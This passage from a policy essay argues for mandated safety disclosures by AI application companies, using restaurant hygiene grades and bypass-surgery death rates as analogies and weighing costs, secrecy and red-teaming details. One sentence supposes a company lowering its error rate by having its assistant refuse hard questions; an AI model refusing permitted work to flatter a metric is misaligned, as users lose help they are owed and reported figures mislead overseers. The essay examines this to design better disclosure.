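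Los Angeles County began posting hygiene grades in restaurant windows in 1998. Jin and Leslie (2003) found that inspection scores rose and that fewer people went to the hospital with foodborne illness. But Daniel Ho and two colleagues re-examined the data in 2019 and attributed the apparent drop in illness to the end of a salmonella outbreak in Southern California. Restaurants clearly learned to score better, but it is doubtful that their customers were any safer.

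Disclosure can also do harm. After New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart bypass surgery, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) found that hospitals and surgeons responded partly by operating on healthier patients, and that sicker patients fared worse. An AI company could similarly lower its published error rate by making its assistant refuse hard questions, so the table includes refusals along with errors.

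In these cases, disclosure changed behavior when the disclosed figure was specific and someone was likely to act on it. Whether the change helped anyone depended on how closely the figure tracked the harm. No comparable study exists for the safety claims of AI application companies, so these cases are analogies.

### Objections

Most of the disclosures in the table are counts, which a rival could not use to copy the product, though companies will say that the rules expose trade secrets. The name of the base model is more sensitive, because competitors and customers could see what the company is paying for. But buyers cannot check an inherited claim without that name, and a company that wants to keep its supplier secret can choose not to advertise its product as "built on an aligned model".

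The risk of helping attackers is a better reason for withholding some details. A company that published its 31 successful attacks before fixing the weaknesses they exploited would be giving attackers instructions. It can publish the number and general kind of attacks, as the clinic company does, and keep the wording private. The test messages should also stay private so that companies can't train against them. An outsider would then have to write new messages and couldn't expect exactly the same result.

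Small companies would feel the cost most. At the earlier rate of $100 an hour, the clinic company's tests might take about 210 hours, or $21,000:

- 100 hours to check 3,000 conversations
- 60 hours of red-teaming
- about 33 hours to grade the fine-tuning test
- about 17 hours to label messages for the filter

Writing up the results might take another 16 hours, or $1,600. A company that already runs the tests it advertises would pay only for the write-up under this rule. A company that advertised tests it did not run would also have to pay for the tests, which cost more than the write-up.

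Required documents also tend to become boilerplate. *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, a 2011 article by Ben-Shahar and Schneider, argues that such notices often fail to inform the people they are meant for. Chae and colleagues, who cite the article, reply that readers of model documentation are more expert than ordinary consumers, and that selective disclosure is harder to keep up when a model's card, license and rules of use all have to agree. The first reply is reasonable, but the second is weaker because a license and a list of forbidden uses restrict the customer and contain no evidence of how the model behaves. A required count of failures is harder to copy from a competitor than a paragraph about commitment to safety, although a dishonest company can invent a number, which would expose it to the penalties for deceptive advertising.

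A claim-based rule might also lead companies to stop making safety claims. For most of the current wording this would be a small loss. Suppose that under such a rule 70% of the vendors that red-team publish the required details, and 5% of the others make them up. If 40% of vendors red-team, as in the earlier examples, a buyer who sees the details can be

(0.40 × 0.70) / (0.40 × 0.70 + 0.60 × 0.05) = 0.28 / 0.31 ≈ 90%

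confident that the vendor does the work. For a vendor that publishes nothing, the figure is 0.12/0.69, or about 17%. When the wording was free to copy, the same buyer could be only 41% confident after reading it.

The rule would still not cover a vendor that does no safety testing and makes no safety claims. A hospital group can refuse to buy from such a vendor, but a suicidal teenager choosing a companion app will not compare disclosures. The duty to disclose therefore can't depend on what a company advertises when its users face that kind of danger. California's SB 243 already applies to companion chatbots whatever their operators claim. The state could extend it by requiring each operator to report how many dangerous messages its filter misses on a test set that the state keeps private.
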